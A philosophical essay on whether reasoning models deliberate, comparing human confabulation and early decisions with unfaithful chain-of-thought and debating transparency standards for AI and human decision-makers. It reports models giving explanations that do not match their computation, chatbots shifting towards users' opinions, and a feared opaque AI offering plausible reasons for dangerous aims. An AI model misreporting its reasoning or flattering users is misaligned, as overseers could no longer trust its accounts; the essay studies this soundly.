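# Human confabulation, choice blindness and early decisions as a standard for machine deliberation

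## What deliberation is, and why human failures bear on machines

To deliberate is to compare alternatives by weighing the considerations for and against them, and to make a choice because of that comparison. Philosophers usually discuss deliberation as part of practical reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes as the human capacity to settle by reflection what to do. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people are often wrong about why they chose as they did. More recently, AI researchers have reported something similar in language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many people conclude from this that the models do not deliberate. Whether that follows depends on what deliberation requires and whether people would meet the same requirement.

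An ordinary purchase shows the parts of the definition. Someone buying headphones online has narrowed her options to two pairs, one cheaper and one that blocks out noise. She weighs the price against the noise on her train, remembers that she loses a pair about once a year, and buys the cheaper pair because of that comparison. If the shop had only one pair in stock, she would have had nothing to compare. If she had clicked on the first pair without thinking, she would have had alternatives but not compared them. She could also have compared the two carefully and then picked the cheaper pair because its picture was on the right of the screen, in which case the comparison would not have determined her choice.

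Most of the difficulty lies in the word "because". One test is to ask what would have happened had the considerations been different. If she had read that the cheaper pair breaks within a month, would she have bought the other? If nothing she could have learned would have changed the purchase, her weighing played no part in it, however earnest it felt. The test is only rough, since one option can be so much better that no small change in the facts would alter the choice.

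The definition does not require that the comparison happen in words, that the agent be aware of every step, or that the choice be a good one. It also covers reasoning about what to believe, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes can be understood as weighing considerations for and against a conclusion. That breadth is useful here because in some experiments the model picks an answer to a question, and in others it either acts or holds back.

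### Weighing, knowing and telling the truth

Each of three claims about the woman with the headphones can be true without the others: that she weighed her options, that she knows why she chose, and that the reasons she gives are true. She may have weighed price against noise and be unable to say afterwards which of them decided it. She may know that she bought the pair because a friend has it, but tell her partner it was the battery life. Or, when her flatmate asks, she may guess, as any outsider would, that it was probably the price, and be right without any special knowledge of her reasons.

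So evidence against one of these claims does not automatically count against the others. Suppose an experimenter shows that a person's sincere explanation of her choice is false. That is a good sign that she did not know why she chose as she did. It counts against her having weighed the options only if we assume that anyone who had weighed them would know it and could report it correctly. Much of our evidence that other people weigh their options is that they tell us so. If their reports are unreliable, that evidence is weaker, but this is different from having evidence that they did not deliberate.

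Arguments about machine deliberation often draw on three findings about people: confabulation, choice blindness and early decisions. Confabulation is giving a reason or account that isn't based on what actually produced the choice. Unlike lying, it is sincere. In the best-known example, which Wu (2026) recalls in *Aligning to Illusions*, people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to take the rightmost and then cited differences between the pairs. Choice blindness is failing to report that someone has secretly replaced one's choice, and often giving reasons for the replacement. In Wu's own experiment, people comparing chatbot answers missed 91% of such swaps. People in the stockings study knew which pair they had picked but were mistaken about why, whereas someone who defends a swapped choice seems to be mistaken about what she picked, unless her preference has changed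 without her noticing.

The readiness potential is a slow build-up of electrical activity over motor areas of the brain before a self-initiated movement. In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet reported that it begins before people report intending to move, as Scientific American's *Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too* recounts. This threatens weighing more directly than any false explanation does, because if the brain has settled the matter before the person starts thinking it over, the thinking comes too late to produce the choice.

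### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the network represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called internal activations, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The model uses the activations at the top of the stack to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

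*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses the symbol h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> for the internal state at layer ℓ and generation step t. These states form a grid, with layers along one axis and steps along the other. Someone reading the output sees one token per step and none of the layers.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) represents this as a context C, a reasoning trace R consisting of sentences R<sub>1</sub> to R<sub>n</sub>, and a final answer A, with special markers separating the reasoning from the answer. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer by the same token-by-token procedure, with no separate component for thinking.

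Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, describe how one such model was trained. Its developers began with an ordinary language model and rewarded it for answers that were correct and in the right format. During training, the model's responses grew longer and it began to reconsider what it had already written. The developers also trained the released version on examples of reasoning, some of which human annotators had corrected.

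The result can sound much like a person thinking aloud. Asked how many bolts a robe needs if it takes two of blue fibre and half that much white, the model reaches the right total, three, within a few lines. It then writes "Wait", considers whether "half that much" could mean something else, and arrives at three again, more than once. Marjanović and colleagues warn that such patterns may owe a good deal to the curated training examples, and they say explicitly that calling the chains "thoughts" does not assume any likeness to human thoughts. A written "Wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model's computation has changed course.

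A model's written reasoning can differ from the computation behind it. One reason is that developers may reward correct, well-formatted answers without rewarding accurate descriptions of how the model reached them. Another is that the network can still access the question throughout. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) contrasts a path from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer with a shortcut directly from prompt to answer. When the model takes the shortcut, the reasoning may look sensible and even agree with the answer without having produced it.

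Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, add an architectural reason. A network computes many things in parallel, but written reasoning has to present them one at a time, so it will tend to leave out computations that mattered. Their example is the sum 36 + 59. Researchers who traced one model's activations found that it combined something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size with features that calculated the sum. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The model gave this explanation after answering, whereas a chain of thought is written beforehand, but both have to describe parallel computation in sequential text.

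Faithfulness is the usual word for how closely stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues would accept a simplified account as faithful, as long as it identifies the causally important factors and relates them correctly.

The text can still contribute to the answer. Every token the model writes becomes part of its own input, so during a long calculation it can store intermediate results in the text and use them later. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and other work showing that a model sometimes keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. If a model weighs anything, it could do so in the text, in the activations, or across the two. Showing that the text did not drive a particular answer rules out the text as the place where the weighing happened,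 but does not rule out the activations.

### The puzzle

The case against machine deliberation is short: models invent reasons and settle early, so they do not deliberate. The evidence for settling early includes work by Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, who could often predict from a model's activations, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call on an outside tool. Written out in full, the argument has a line that its supporters rarely state:

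1. Reasoning models sometimes give reasons that did not produce their choices, and an observer can sometimes predict their choices before they write any reasoning.
2. An agent of which this is true does not deliberate.
3. So reasoning models do not deliberate.

The middle line is the hidden premise. It concerns what deliberation requires, so no experiment on a model could establish it by itself. It also applies to people, who sometimes give reasons that did not produce their choices. Experimenters can sometimes predict a person's choice before she reports having made it. If the first line were about people, the argument would conclude that they do not deliberate either. Few accept that. Most of us think that a patient who spends a week comparing two treatments, and then picks one based on that comparison, has deliberated if anyone ever has.

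The premise looks less secure when its two claims are considered separately. The claim about invented reasons assumes that anyone who weighs options will also report the weighing truthfully, and the headphone buyer who cannot say what decided the choice is a counterexample. The claim about settling early is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what produced the choice. But it assumes that any weighing has to happen while the person says she is thinking, or while the model is writing. Before a model produces its first token of reasoning, it has already passed the whole question, along with descriptions of any tools it may use, through every layer. It could have compared the options during that processing. The early signal could equally be a crude association with some word in the question, and we cannot tell which it is just because the choice is predictable. Esakkiraja and colleagues word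 their conclusion with some care, saying that models can encode a choice "before they begin to deliberate in text".

The puzzle doesn't show that models deliberate, because a conclusion can be true even when an argument for it is bad. The human comparison may also be looser than it looks. Barez and colleagues describe the human phenomena as only "conceptually similar" to what happens in models, and call one of the parallels they draw speculative.

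### Failing once and lacking the capacity

The argument also begins with "sometimes" and ends with "do not", but failing to deliberate on one occasion is different from being unable to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes practical reason as "like other capacities" in that it "is not necessarily successful". Its example is someone who judges that she ought to get back to work on a paper but reads a mystery novel for another hour. We conclude only that she did not act on her judgement this time, not that she cannot. Similarly, a person who confabulates about stockings may weigh job offers carefully the next day.

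Deliberation should be easiest when a choice matters, there is time to think, and the relevant considerations are plainly in view. If changing those considerations never changes the choice even then, that would count against the capacity to deliberate. A single swapped preference or early signal is far from enough to show this. Barez and colleagues discuss a related proposal that researchers should judge the faithfulness of written reasoning task by task, because a model may rely on that reasoning for a hard problem but only add it to an easy answer it reached without it.

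However, the distinction is a stronger defense of people than of models. We have often seen people's choices change when their reasons change, and we have to weigh a laboratory failure against all of that experience. We may have no such record of successes for a model, and whether it has the capacity at all can be the point in dispute. Saying that a model merely failed on this occasion assumes that it succeeds on others, and someone has to show that it does.

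### Four responses

Much of the philosophical debate behind the puzzle is about transparency, meaning how far anyone can find out the real grounds of a decision, and it often concerns decision tools that are not reasoning models. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in numbered premises and rejects the inference that a system no less transparent than people is transparent enough. Neither work is about whether machines deliberate. Applying their arguments to that question takes an extra step, because a decision can be opaque to everyone and still result from weighing considerations.

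There are four main responses to the puzzle. On the same-standard view, we should ask no more of machines than people can meet, so confabulating or settling early disqualifies a model only if it disqualifies people too. On the stricter-standard view, it is fair to ask more of machines because they differ from people in ways that matter, such as how stable and safe their hidden processes are. On the self-regulation view, human reason-giving has a special standing because people then act on the reasons they give, so an initially inaccurate account can become true of the person who gave it. On the sceptical view, the hidden premise is correct, and we have to accept that neither people nor models deliberate as they appear to.

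## The view that machines need only meet the standard people meet

The best-developed case for holding people and machines to one standard comes from a dispute about software that helps officials decide who gets bail, parole or a loan. Zerilli and colleagues wrote about these tools several years before reasoning models appeared, so defending machine deliberation on similar grounds requires a new argument, with a premise that theirs did not need.

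Zerilli and colleagues were responding to demands like that of a House of Lords committee, which held in 2018 that no one should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can generate a full explanation of its decisions. The committee also wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in some fields, even if those systems were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they object that such proposals require machines to expose their inner workings in fields where human decision-makers cannot expose theirs.

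### How opaque people are

Proponents of this view quote a researcher on lending who thinks that much of a human credit checker's decision depends on the first few seconds and on how much the checker likes the applicant. They also cite a review of research on courts, which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways, although nearly all of them try to be impartial. They add that a judge who has settled on a fair outcome but has no precedent for it may search the case law until she finds support for it. When a judge states how much weight she gave to each factor in a sentence, they argue, nobody can see how her brain arrived at those weights.

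This evidence is uneven. The remark about lending is one researcher's opinion, not a measurement. The judge who hunts for a precedent may know why she decided as she did, in which case she is concealing the cause rather than confabulating. The research on publicity is more relevant to the argument because it concerns people who intend to be fair but are influenced anyway. The evidence makes it plausible that official reasons are often a poor guide to causes, but it doesn't establish how often, and it doesn't compare people and machines on the same task.

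Human decisions may seem clearer than machine decisions because we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide, as the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest (reported in Young, 2022). The way people talk may also contribute. In *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, Reed, Grieman and Early (2021) imagine a car hitting a pedestrian at dusk. If the car is automated, investigators can report that it first classified the pedestrian as a plastic bag, with probability 0.82, then as a person, with probability 0.91, and braked too late. A human driver would say that she mistook him for a rubbish bag because his coat was flapping, and braked hard once she realised. The two accounts have much the same content. Hers sounds certain, but it depends on her memory of what she was thinking, and a court would have to judge how likely it is to be true. Reed and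 colleagues find one difference that matters for deliberation, which is that the driver's account includes her intentions, whereas a human interpreter would have to construct any such story about the car.

### Reasons and mechanisms

Zerilli and colleagues think that human reasons do a different job from descriptions of a mechanism, and they do not conclude that such reasons are worthless. Someone may spend months deciding whether to have a child and later explain the decision in three sentences, naming the factor that mattered most and briefly saying why. Such an explanation is usually enough for practical reason. Official decisions differ from personal ones in content and often in stakes, but Zerilli and colleagues argue that both have the same form because they start from what someone believes and wants.

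Zerilli and colleagues make this more precise with a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes three ways of explaining and predicting what something does. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's material. From the design stance, we ignore the material and consider how the parts work together. A child who knows which button starts a video recorder is taking this stance. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and expect it to do what makes sense given its beliefs and goals. Their example is Mary, who stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A catalogue of her brain states would be far longer and would not help a friend who wanted to know why she stayed in.

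The intentional stance also works on some machines. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer, an example that *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) develops. An opponent can list the computer's legal moves, rank them by how well they help it win, and expect it to play one of the best few, all without knowing anything about its circuits.

The argument about decision tools then goes roughly as follows:

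1. An explanation of a decision is good enough if it lets people judge whether the decision was justified.
2. For human decisions, explanations at the level of reasons are good enough, although they leave the mechanism hidden.
3. Decision tools do the same kind of work, and people can explain their outputs at a similar level.
4. So explanations at that level should normally be good enough for decision tools too.

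"Normally" allows for exceptions. Zerilli and colleagues say that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulators might then want to get the best possible performance from it. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, uses the same general strategy to defend trust in science that relies on AI, appealing to similarities between human and AI opacity.

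### A loan refused twice

Suppose a self-employed plumber asks a bank for £12,000 to replace his van. A loan officer turns him down, and so does a credit model, a neural network trained on past loans to estimate who will default. The officer says the plumber missed two payments last year and his income varies too much. To explain the network's refusal, the bank uses software that fits a much simpler model to the network's scores for similar applicants. The software lists the missed payments as the largest factor against him, followed by his uneven income, and lists his long experience as a factor in his favour. It also indicates that he would have got the loan without the missed payments.

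| Stance | Loan officer | Credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Activity in her nerve cells | Currents in the computer's chips |
| Design | How her attention, memory and judgement work together | The network's layers and connection weights |
| Intentional | She thinks missed payments are a bad sign, and wants to avoid bad loans | It treats missed payments as a sign of default, and its task is to estimate that risk |

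The plumber can use either explanation in the bottom row. If one of the missed payments was the bank's own error, he can say so and ask for another decision. Neither the network's connection weights nor a scan of the officer's brain would help him.

Both explanations could also be wrong about the cause. The officer may have disliked the plumber because of his muddy boots and found the missed payments in his file afterwards. The network may have relied on his postcode, which happened to correlate with missed payments among the similar applicants. The bank can test the network more easily, because it can run the same application again with the missed payments removed, whereas the officer would remember the plumber. Zerilli and colleagues write that, as far as they knew, nobody writing on explainable AI had argued that decision tools have more potential for transparency than people, and they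 treat this as one reason against a double standard. If machines are easier to test in this way, that reason is weaker.

### Hill's objection

Hill reconstructs the double-standard argument in three lines:

1. People who make decisions are no more transparent than opaque AI systems that do the same.
2. If that is so, the worry that these systems ought to be more transparent is misplaced.
3. So the worry is misplaced.

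He rejects the second line. In his view, we can accept human opacity because we have a good idea of what it hides. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, in similar environments, and are much the same from one person to the next. AI systems change quickly, and their developers give them different data and different goals. In his most dramatic example, no human official would decide to turn the universe into paper clips, but some theorists fear that an opaque AI might, as a strange way of carrying out its instructions. It could also offer plausible reasons along the way, which would make the danger harder to notice. He also expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, while AI may produce new forms of discrimination and new ways of hiding them.

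The loan example shows why this objection is serious. A manager can look out for a prejudice against muddy boots because it is familiar. A network might instead mark down every applicant who fills in the form in capital letters, and years might pass before anyone thought to check.

The best reply uses a principle that Zerilli and colleagues had already set out, that standards should depend on the stakes of a decision and not on who or what makes it. To the complaint that a single algorithm can affect millions of people, they answer that a supreme court can too, and that decisions on that scale call for close scrutiny in either case. Similarly, if some AI systems are dangerous, we should examine them more closely for that reason, and doing so is not a double standard. Hill could accept most of this, since he says we should not entrust decisions to new kinds of humans whose hidden processes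 were as varied, and as indifferent to our concerns, as those of AI may be.

But the reply works only if "stakes" includes the chance that something strange will happen. The officer and the network are deciding about the same van, so the stakes in the ordinary sense are equal, but Hill argues that the network's hidden process is less predictable. A defender of the common standard who lets it vary with risk has therefore accepted his conclusion wherever the risk from AI is greater. She can still deny that transparency is the right remedy. The bank could run the network on a hundred thousand old applications and look for odd patterns, and Zerilli and colleagues recommend regular performance audits for sensitive decisions such as parole. This seems a good answer for a credit model, which takes a limited set of inputs and returns a score, but it is less convincing for a system that acts in settings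 its developers cannot list in advance, where Hill's worry is greatest.

### When reasons are not enough

Zerilli later gave a fuller account of when an explanation in terms of reasons is enough. The explanation must be brief and intelligible, usually because it has the form of beliefs and goals, and must track the system's behaviour, so that someone who has it can predict what the system will do with new inputs. His example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. The explanation "It takes snow as a sign of a wolf" meets both conditions and also shows that the classifier's grounds were bad.

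He says a deeper explanation, at the level of design, is needed when a shallower one does not predict well enough, or when engineers have to repair a system. Very simple systems may also require a full account because they produce nothing that adequately resembles a decision. The same need arises when a system relies on a correlation that nobody can interpret. A medical system might associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia, which doctors could explain by the more aggressive treatment that asthmatic patients receive. Without such an explanation, people who know the system's "reason" still cannot tell whether to act on it.

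This account is difficult to extend to reasoning models for two reasons. First, Zerilli assumes that the systems he discusses are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. This was reasonable for a network that assigns risk scores, but a reasoning model writes its own explanations, and users would need evidence that these match its behaviour. Second, he accepts explanations that name the wrong cause if they predict well. Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending uses age and criminal history but has no information about race. He says an explanation that cites race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores, since race is correlated with the factors the tool uses.

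Others doubt that transparency was ever the right goal. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), which takes up the double-standard debate, holds that what we ask for is "not full transparency but justification to an extent". Some philosophers go further and argue that showing why a decision is right, however the system reached it, serves every purpose for which people want transparency, and serves it better. If the plumber learns that the network relied on his postcode, he still does not know whether he is a bad risk, which he needs to know to contest the refusal. The same goes for fairness. A bank might hold black applicants to a higher credit score than white ones while giving each person a plausible reason. An auditor could discover this by comparing the stated reasons across many cases, without looking inside the network.

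Under this proposal, a second AI system could write the argument for the first one's recommendation, and a human official would read it before deciding. The danger is that the second system will make bad recommendations sound good. Defenders of the proposal reply that an argument for a wrong decision is more likely to contain a mistake that an expert can catch. They may be right, but *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) gives some reason for caution. People like explanations that are selective, suited to the listener, and clear about why one thing happened and not another, and language models are very good at producing text with those features. Zerilli and colleagues had listed almost the same features as typical of explanations at the level of reasons. An explanation can therefore have the form they recommend and still have little connection to what happened.

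### From transparency to deliberation

Transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a decision to involve weighing. A bank could replace its network with a printed scorecard that takes off ten points for each missed payment, and refuse anyone who scores below sixty. The scorecard would be completely transparent, but hardly anyone would say that it deliberates. Showing that a model is as transparent as a person therefore doesn't show whether it weighs anything.

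The proposal about justification widens the gap. A second system may supply an excellent argument that played no part in the decision. That might be fine for the plumber, but reasons added later cannot show that any comparison took place.

A parallel argument about deliberation would have to look more like this:

1. People sometimes confabulate, and observers can sometimes predict their choices early.
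2. These failures do not show that people don't deliberate.
3. The corresponding failures in models are like the human ones in kind and in frequency.
4. So the failures in models do not show that models don't deliberate.

The third line, the extra premise, is not needed against someone who says that any failure of this sort rules out deliberation, because people fail in this way and still deliberate, whatever is true of models. But a critic can make the narrower claim that deliberation is ruled out by failures of a particular kind, or by failures that happen often enough. The comparison with people answers that claim only if the failures of models and people are alike. Even then, it only removes an objection and doesn't show that models deliberate, since a thermostat also never misreports its reasons and does not deliberate.

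Hill's objection does not apply directly to deliberation, because a hidden process can involve weighing whether or not it is safe. A poisoner who carefully compares two poisons, for example, is deliberating. Hill's suspicion that similar explanations may conceal very different processes still applies, and it is a doubt about whether human and machine failures are alike in kind.

So far the evidence mostly shows a resemblance in what people and models say. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* suggests that models may exhibit a "structural analog" of confabulation, producing plausible explanations with no connection to the actual causes. It also points out that patients who confabulate believe what they say, and it is unclear what would count as a model believing its own explanation. Barez and colleagues draw a comparison with split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut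 the main connection between the halves of the brain. In these patients, the half that controls language explains actions that the other half began. One network produces both a model's reasoning and its answer, with no similar break between them, so when its explanation misses the cause, a severed connection is probably not the reason.

Some failures may have no close human counterpart. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compares certain unfaithful reasoning to motivated reasoning in people, but warns of a separate problem when developers generate thousands of candidate answers and select the one that looks best, which can favour reasoning that is polished but wrong. A loan officer does not write a thousand explanations and send the most persuasive one. This difference matters more for how far to trust the explanation than for whether the machine weighed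 any considerations.

Frequency is harder to compare, because error rates for people and models are comparable only if both took the same test. In most studies of confabulation, people explain a choice after making it, whereas a reasoning model writes its reasoning before it answers. A better comparison would give loan officers and a model the same applications, then change one fact at a time, with different officers judging the altered versions. It would count how often the stated reason was one that affected the decision. If the officers' reasons passed this test eight times in ten and the model's only one time in ten, the officers' record would not excuse the model's, even if their failures were the same in kind. If the two rates were close, a critic would need another reason to hold the model to a higher standard.

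## The view that machines should meet a stricter standard

Some philosophers think we should ask more of machines even where people do no better. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Adams, 2023) names Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh as defenders of this position. They agree with Zerilli and colleagues that important decisions should be as transparent as we can reasonably make them. If we can reasonably make a machine more transparent than a person, we already have some reason to do so. Günther and Kasirzadeh, like Zerilli and colleagues, are writing about decision tools, not deliberation.

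*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of 44 papers on AI systems that support doctors' decisions, found 27 arguing that such systems need not be explainable and 17 arguing that they must be. A major argument against requiring explainability is that doctors' own decisions are opaque too.

### Two arguments for a double standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh begin with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 Max 8, had software that adjusted its angle in flight. The software relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor sent a false signal, the software pushed the plane's nose down. An investigator most needs to know that one faulty sensor could bring the plane down. We leave this out if we take Dennett's intentional stance and say that the software "believed" the plane was going up and "decided" to correct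 this. Many different designs could have led to the same false "belief", and each would need a different repair. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that in such cases we need an explanation of the design, and perhaps should prefer it to one based on beliefs and decisions.

People malfunction too, as when someone with coprolalia, a symptom of certain neurological disorders, swears involuntarily. We explain the swearing by the disorder, not by a wish to insult anyone. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept this, so they have to explain why people and machines shouldn't meet the same standard. One practical reason is that neuroscientists cannot yet trace most human decisions to the wiring of the brain, whereas engineers usually know the architecture of the algorithms they build. Engineers can also change that architecture, which makes them more responsible for what an algorithm does than any of us is for how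 other people decide. The stricter standard is only a default, though, and could be relaxed if it might keep a powerful but opaque system out of a field where the system might bring a breakthrough.

This argument is convincing about faulty machines, but Zerilli also wants explanations of the design when engineers have to repair a system. The remaining dispute is about how often anyone needs those explanations when nothing has gone wrong.

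The other argument is about systems that work properly. A neural network that decides whether a picture contains a dog might take in 1,200 numbers, each representing the colour of a pixel, and combine them into more complex features, such as x<sub>1</sub><sup>7</sup> · 1/x<sub>2</sub><sup>3</sup> · x<sub>4</sub> · ∛x<sub>5</sub>. Some features correspond to an edge or a pattern of colour, but nobody can say what this one represents, so nobody can translate it into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". Perhaps the network would have answered "dog" if the second pixel had been blue, but the same change may not have that effect on the next picture, and the intentional stance applies only when it lets us predict a system's behaviour reliably.

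Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a proper black box. Other software can approximate what it does in more familiar terms, but we cannot check the approximation against a feature whose meaning we don't know. They conclude that we have to explain these systems by their design until better methods are available.

This doesn't obviously require more of the machine. A bank that asks a customer without a passport for two other documents isn't holding her to a higher standard of identification. The two arguments also don't fit together well. The case for requiring more of machines depends partly on their being easier to understand at the level of design, but a full description of the dog network would consist of its layers, connection weights and many formulas like the one above. This might help an engineer find a fault, but it wouldn't give anyone else a usable reason for the answer.

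Reasoning models write their reasons in ordinary sentences, so an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals always seems to be available. But if their activations contain features as hard to read as the dog network's, the written reasons could be another approximation that nobody has checked.

### Copies, privacy and social setting

If a loan officer turns the plumber down because of his muddy boots, he can try another branch. But if every branch uses the same model, he and every applicant like him will meet the same fault everywhere. This seems a good reason to test a widely used model more thoroughly than any single officer, although a repair can also reach every copy. People can also generalise too far from one AI to others. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that an AI agent's immoral action affected people's moral judgements of AIs in general more than a person's immoral action affected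 their judgements of humans in general. Generalising this way is sensible when the AIs are copies of one model, but much less so when different companies built them from different data.

Privacy is a reason to ask less of people than of machines. Most of us would hesitate to scan a judge's mind even if the scan could reveal all her thoughts, and a machine may have no comparable claim to privacy. The law already respects people's privacy in personal matters. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) recount in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that before 1969, American couples had to show that one spouse had done something wrong, such as committing adultery, to get a divorce. Every state now lets couples divorce without explaining themselves.

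But a judge's reasons for a sentence are hardly private in the same way. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that opaque decisions can threaten the autonomy of the people they affect whether a human or an AI system makes them, so this reason for transparency applies equally to both. Privacy therefore limits how far we may pry into an official's mind, but does little to excuse her from giving reasons.

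Adams gives a different reason for a stricter standard, which is that we can often explain a human decision from its social setting. A doctor may be unable to say why she suspected pneumonia, but someone who knows how her profession trains its members and what her colleagues treat as normal may be able to work it out. Adams sees no reason to prefer the doctor's own explanation to one we find ourselves, and he thinks we cannot explain AI decisions from their social setting. That claim is harder to maintain for a language model, which has learned from enormous amounts of text in which people state and argue about such norms. However, a model that can recite a norm may not follow it, so the text it learned from would explain its decisions only if someone showed that the model follows the norms in that text.

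### Where the law might ask more

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, compared what the law could reasonably require of people and of AI systems. They say an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: which factors mattered most, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases received different decisions. Investigators can often answer these questions for an AI system by varying its inputs, as the bank could with its credit model.

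The law might require more of people than of AI systems when a question comes up only after the decision. A doctor who is sued by a patient can usually give reasons for a diagnosis that she didn't explain at the time. An AI system can do this only if its designers arranged to store the right records and decided in advance which terms an explanation might need. If a lawsuit concerns age and nobody recorded the applicants' ages, investigators may be unable to tell whether the system used another factor as a substitute for age.

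Language models have changed this, since they will answer almost any question about an earlier decision. But they may have no accurate record of it, as when a model described carrying the one in a sum it had done differently. The doctor may not have one either, since Doshi-Velez and colleagues themselves describe people as "notoriously inaccurate" when they explain decisions afterwards. Her advantage may be that she can always give an account, whether or not it is true.

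The law might require explanations from AI systems where it now exempts people to protect them from pressure. An American judge has to explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. One justification is that jurors who had to defend a verdict in public might choose a popular one over a legally correct one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues see no need to shield AI systems in this way, because the systems feel no social pressure and their designers can have them store their inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly. The argument about pressure is weaker for today's chatbots, which often shift towards the user's opinion. The argument about records still holds, but a perfect record of activations is useful only to someone who can interpret it.

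In a few cases, we could hold a machine to a standard that no person can meet, by requiring proof that it follows its rules. If people agree on precise rules for counting votes, for example, programmers may be able to prove that a system follows them. Most decisions can't be specified precisely enough for this.

Despite these differences, Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended holding AI systems and people to the same standard for now. Under this standard, an AI system should be able to explain itself wherever the law would require a person to. A weaker requirement would let decision-makers use software to avoid accountability. Requiring explanations more widely, even from a toaster, could hold back useful systems for little benefit. They expected the standards to need revision as the technology changed, so they support the stricter-standard view only as one that may prove right in particular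 areas.

### Overrating our understanding of people

People may hold machines to a stricter standard partly because they overestimate how well they understand human decisions. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, describes a series of experiments in which Bonezzi and colleagues asked people online to consider how either a human expert or an algorithm would make one of three decisions: judging a defendant's risk of reoffending, looking for disease in an MRI scan, or choosing whom to hire from a video interview. In all three cases, people who read about the human expert thought they understood the process better than those who read about the algorithm. Another group had to explain the process before rating their understanding, which tends to show people how little they know. Their ratings were lower for both the expert and the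 algorithm, but the drop was larger for the expert, and in some cases the gap between the two disappeared.

Two further experiments suggest where the illusion comes from. Telling participants that non-experts could easily judge the risk of reoffending made them feel that they understood the human expert better, but didn't change how well they felt they understood the algorithm. Asking participants to think about how they differed from a radiologist made them feel that they understood the radiologist less, but thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect. Bonezzi and colleagues infer that we imagine how we would decide and assume that experts do much the same.

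Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, give an idea of how large such an effect can be. They asked 130 people to imagine needing an infusion after eating spoiled food, with either pharmacists or robots preparing it. On a seven-point scale, people's sense of understanding the pharmacists' work fell from 5.65 to 4.51 after they tried to explain it. For the robots it barely changed, from 3.30 to 3.27. In another experiment, participants again felt they understood pharmacists better, but on three factual questions, those asked about pharmacists averaged 1.14 correct answers and those asked about robots averaged 0.95. Each question had three options, so guessing would give an average of 1.

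*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports a similar illusion about doctors in experiments with 2,699 participants. The illusion made people more reluctant to use medical algorithms.

The experiments measured how well people felt they understood a decision, and in some cases their trust or willingness to use a service, but not what explanations they would insist on. The results therefore don't quite show that the illusion makes people demand fewer explanations from human experts. The illusion also doesn't seem to account for the whole gap between human experts and machines. In the infusion study, pharmacists still led by 1.24 points, about half of the original gap, after people had tried to explain the process. People also have other motives for preferring human experts. *People underestimate the errors made by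 algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism prediction* cites earlier findings that patients prefer them partly because they believe machines disregard individual circumstances.

Even if the illusion explained why most people favour a double standard, it would discredit only that motive. A regulator who thought judges were as opaque as neural networks could still ask more of a network because one fault would affect every copy, or because engineers could fix the fault. The illusion is a bigger problem for arguments that depend on knowing how people decide. Adams's argument depends on our being able to reconstruct a doctor's reasons from her surroundings, and Hill's depends on the hidden processes in people being stable and predictable. We may be overconfident about both. Hill could answer that long experience of what people do lets us predict them without understanding how they decide.

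The findings also don't settle which standard should change. Bonezzi and colleagues worry about holding accurate algorithms to higher standards than less accurate people. But someone who discovers that she understands judges less well than she thought could also hold judges to a higher standard.

### Relying on a machine and judging whether it deliberates

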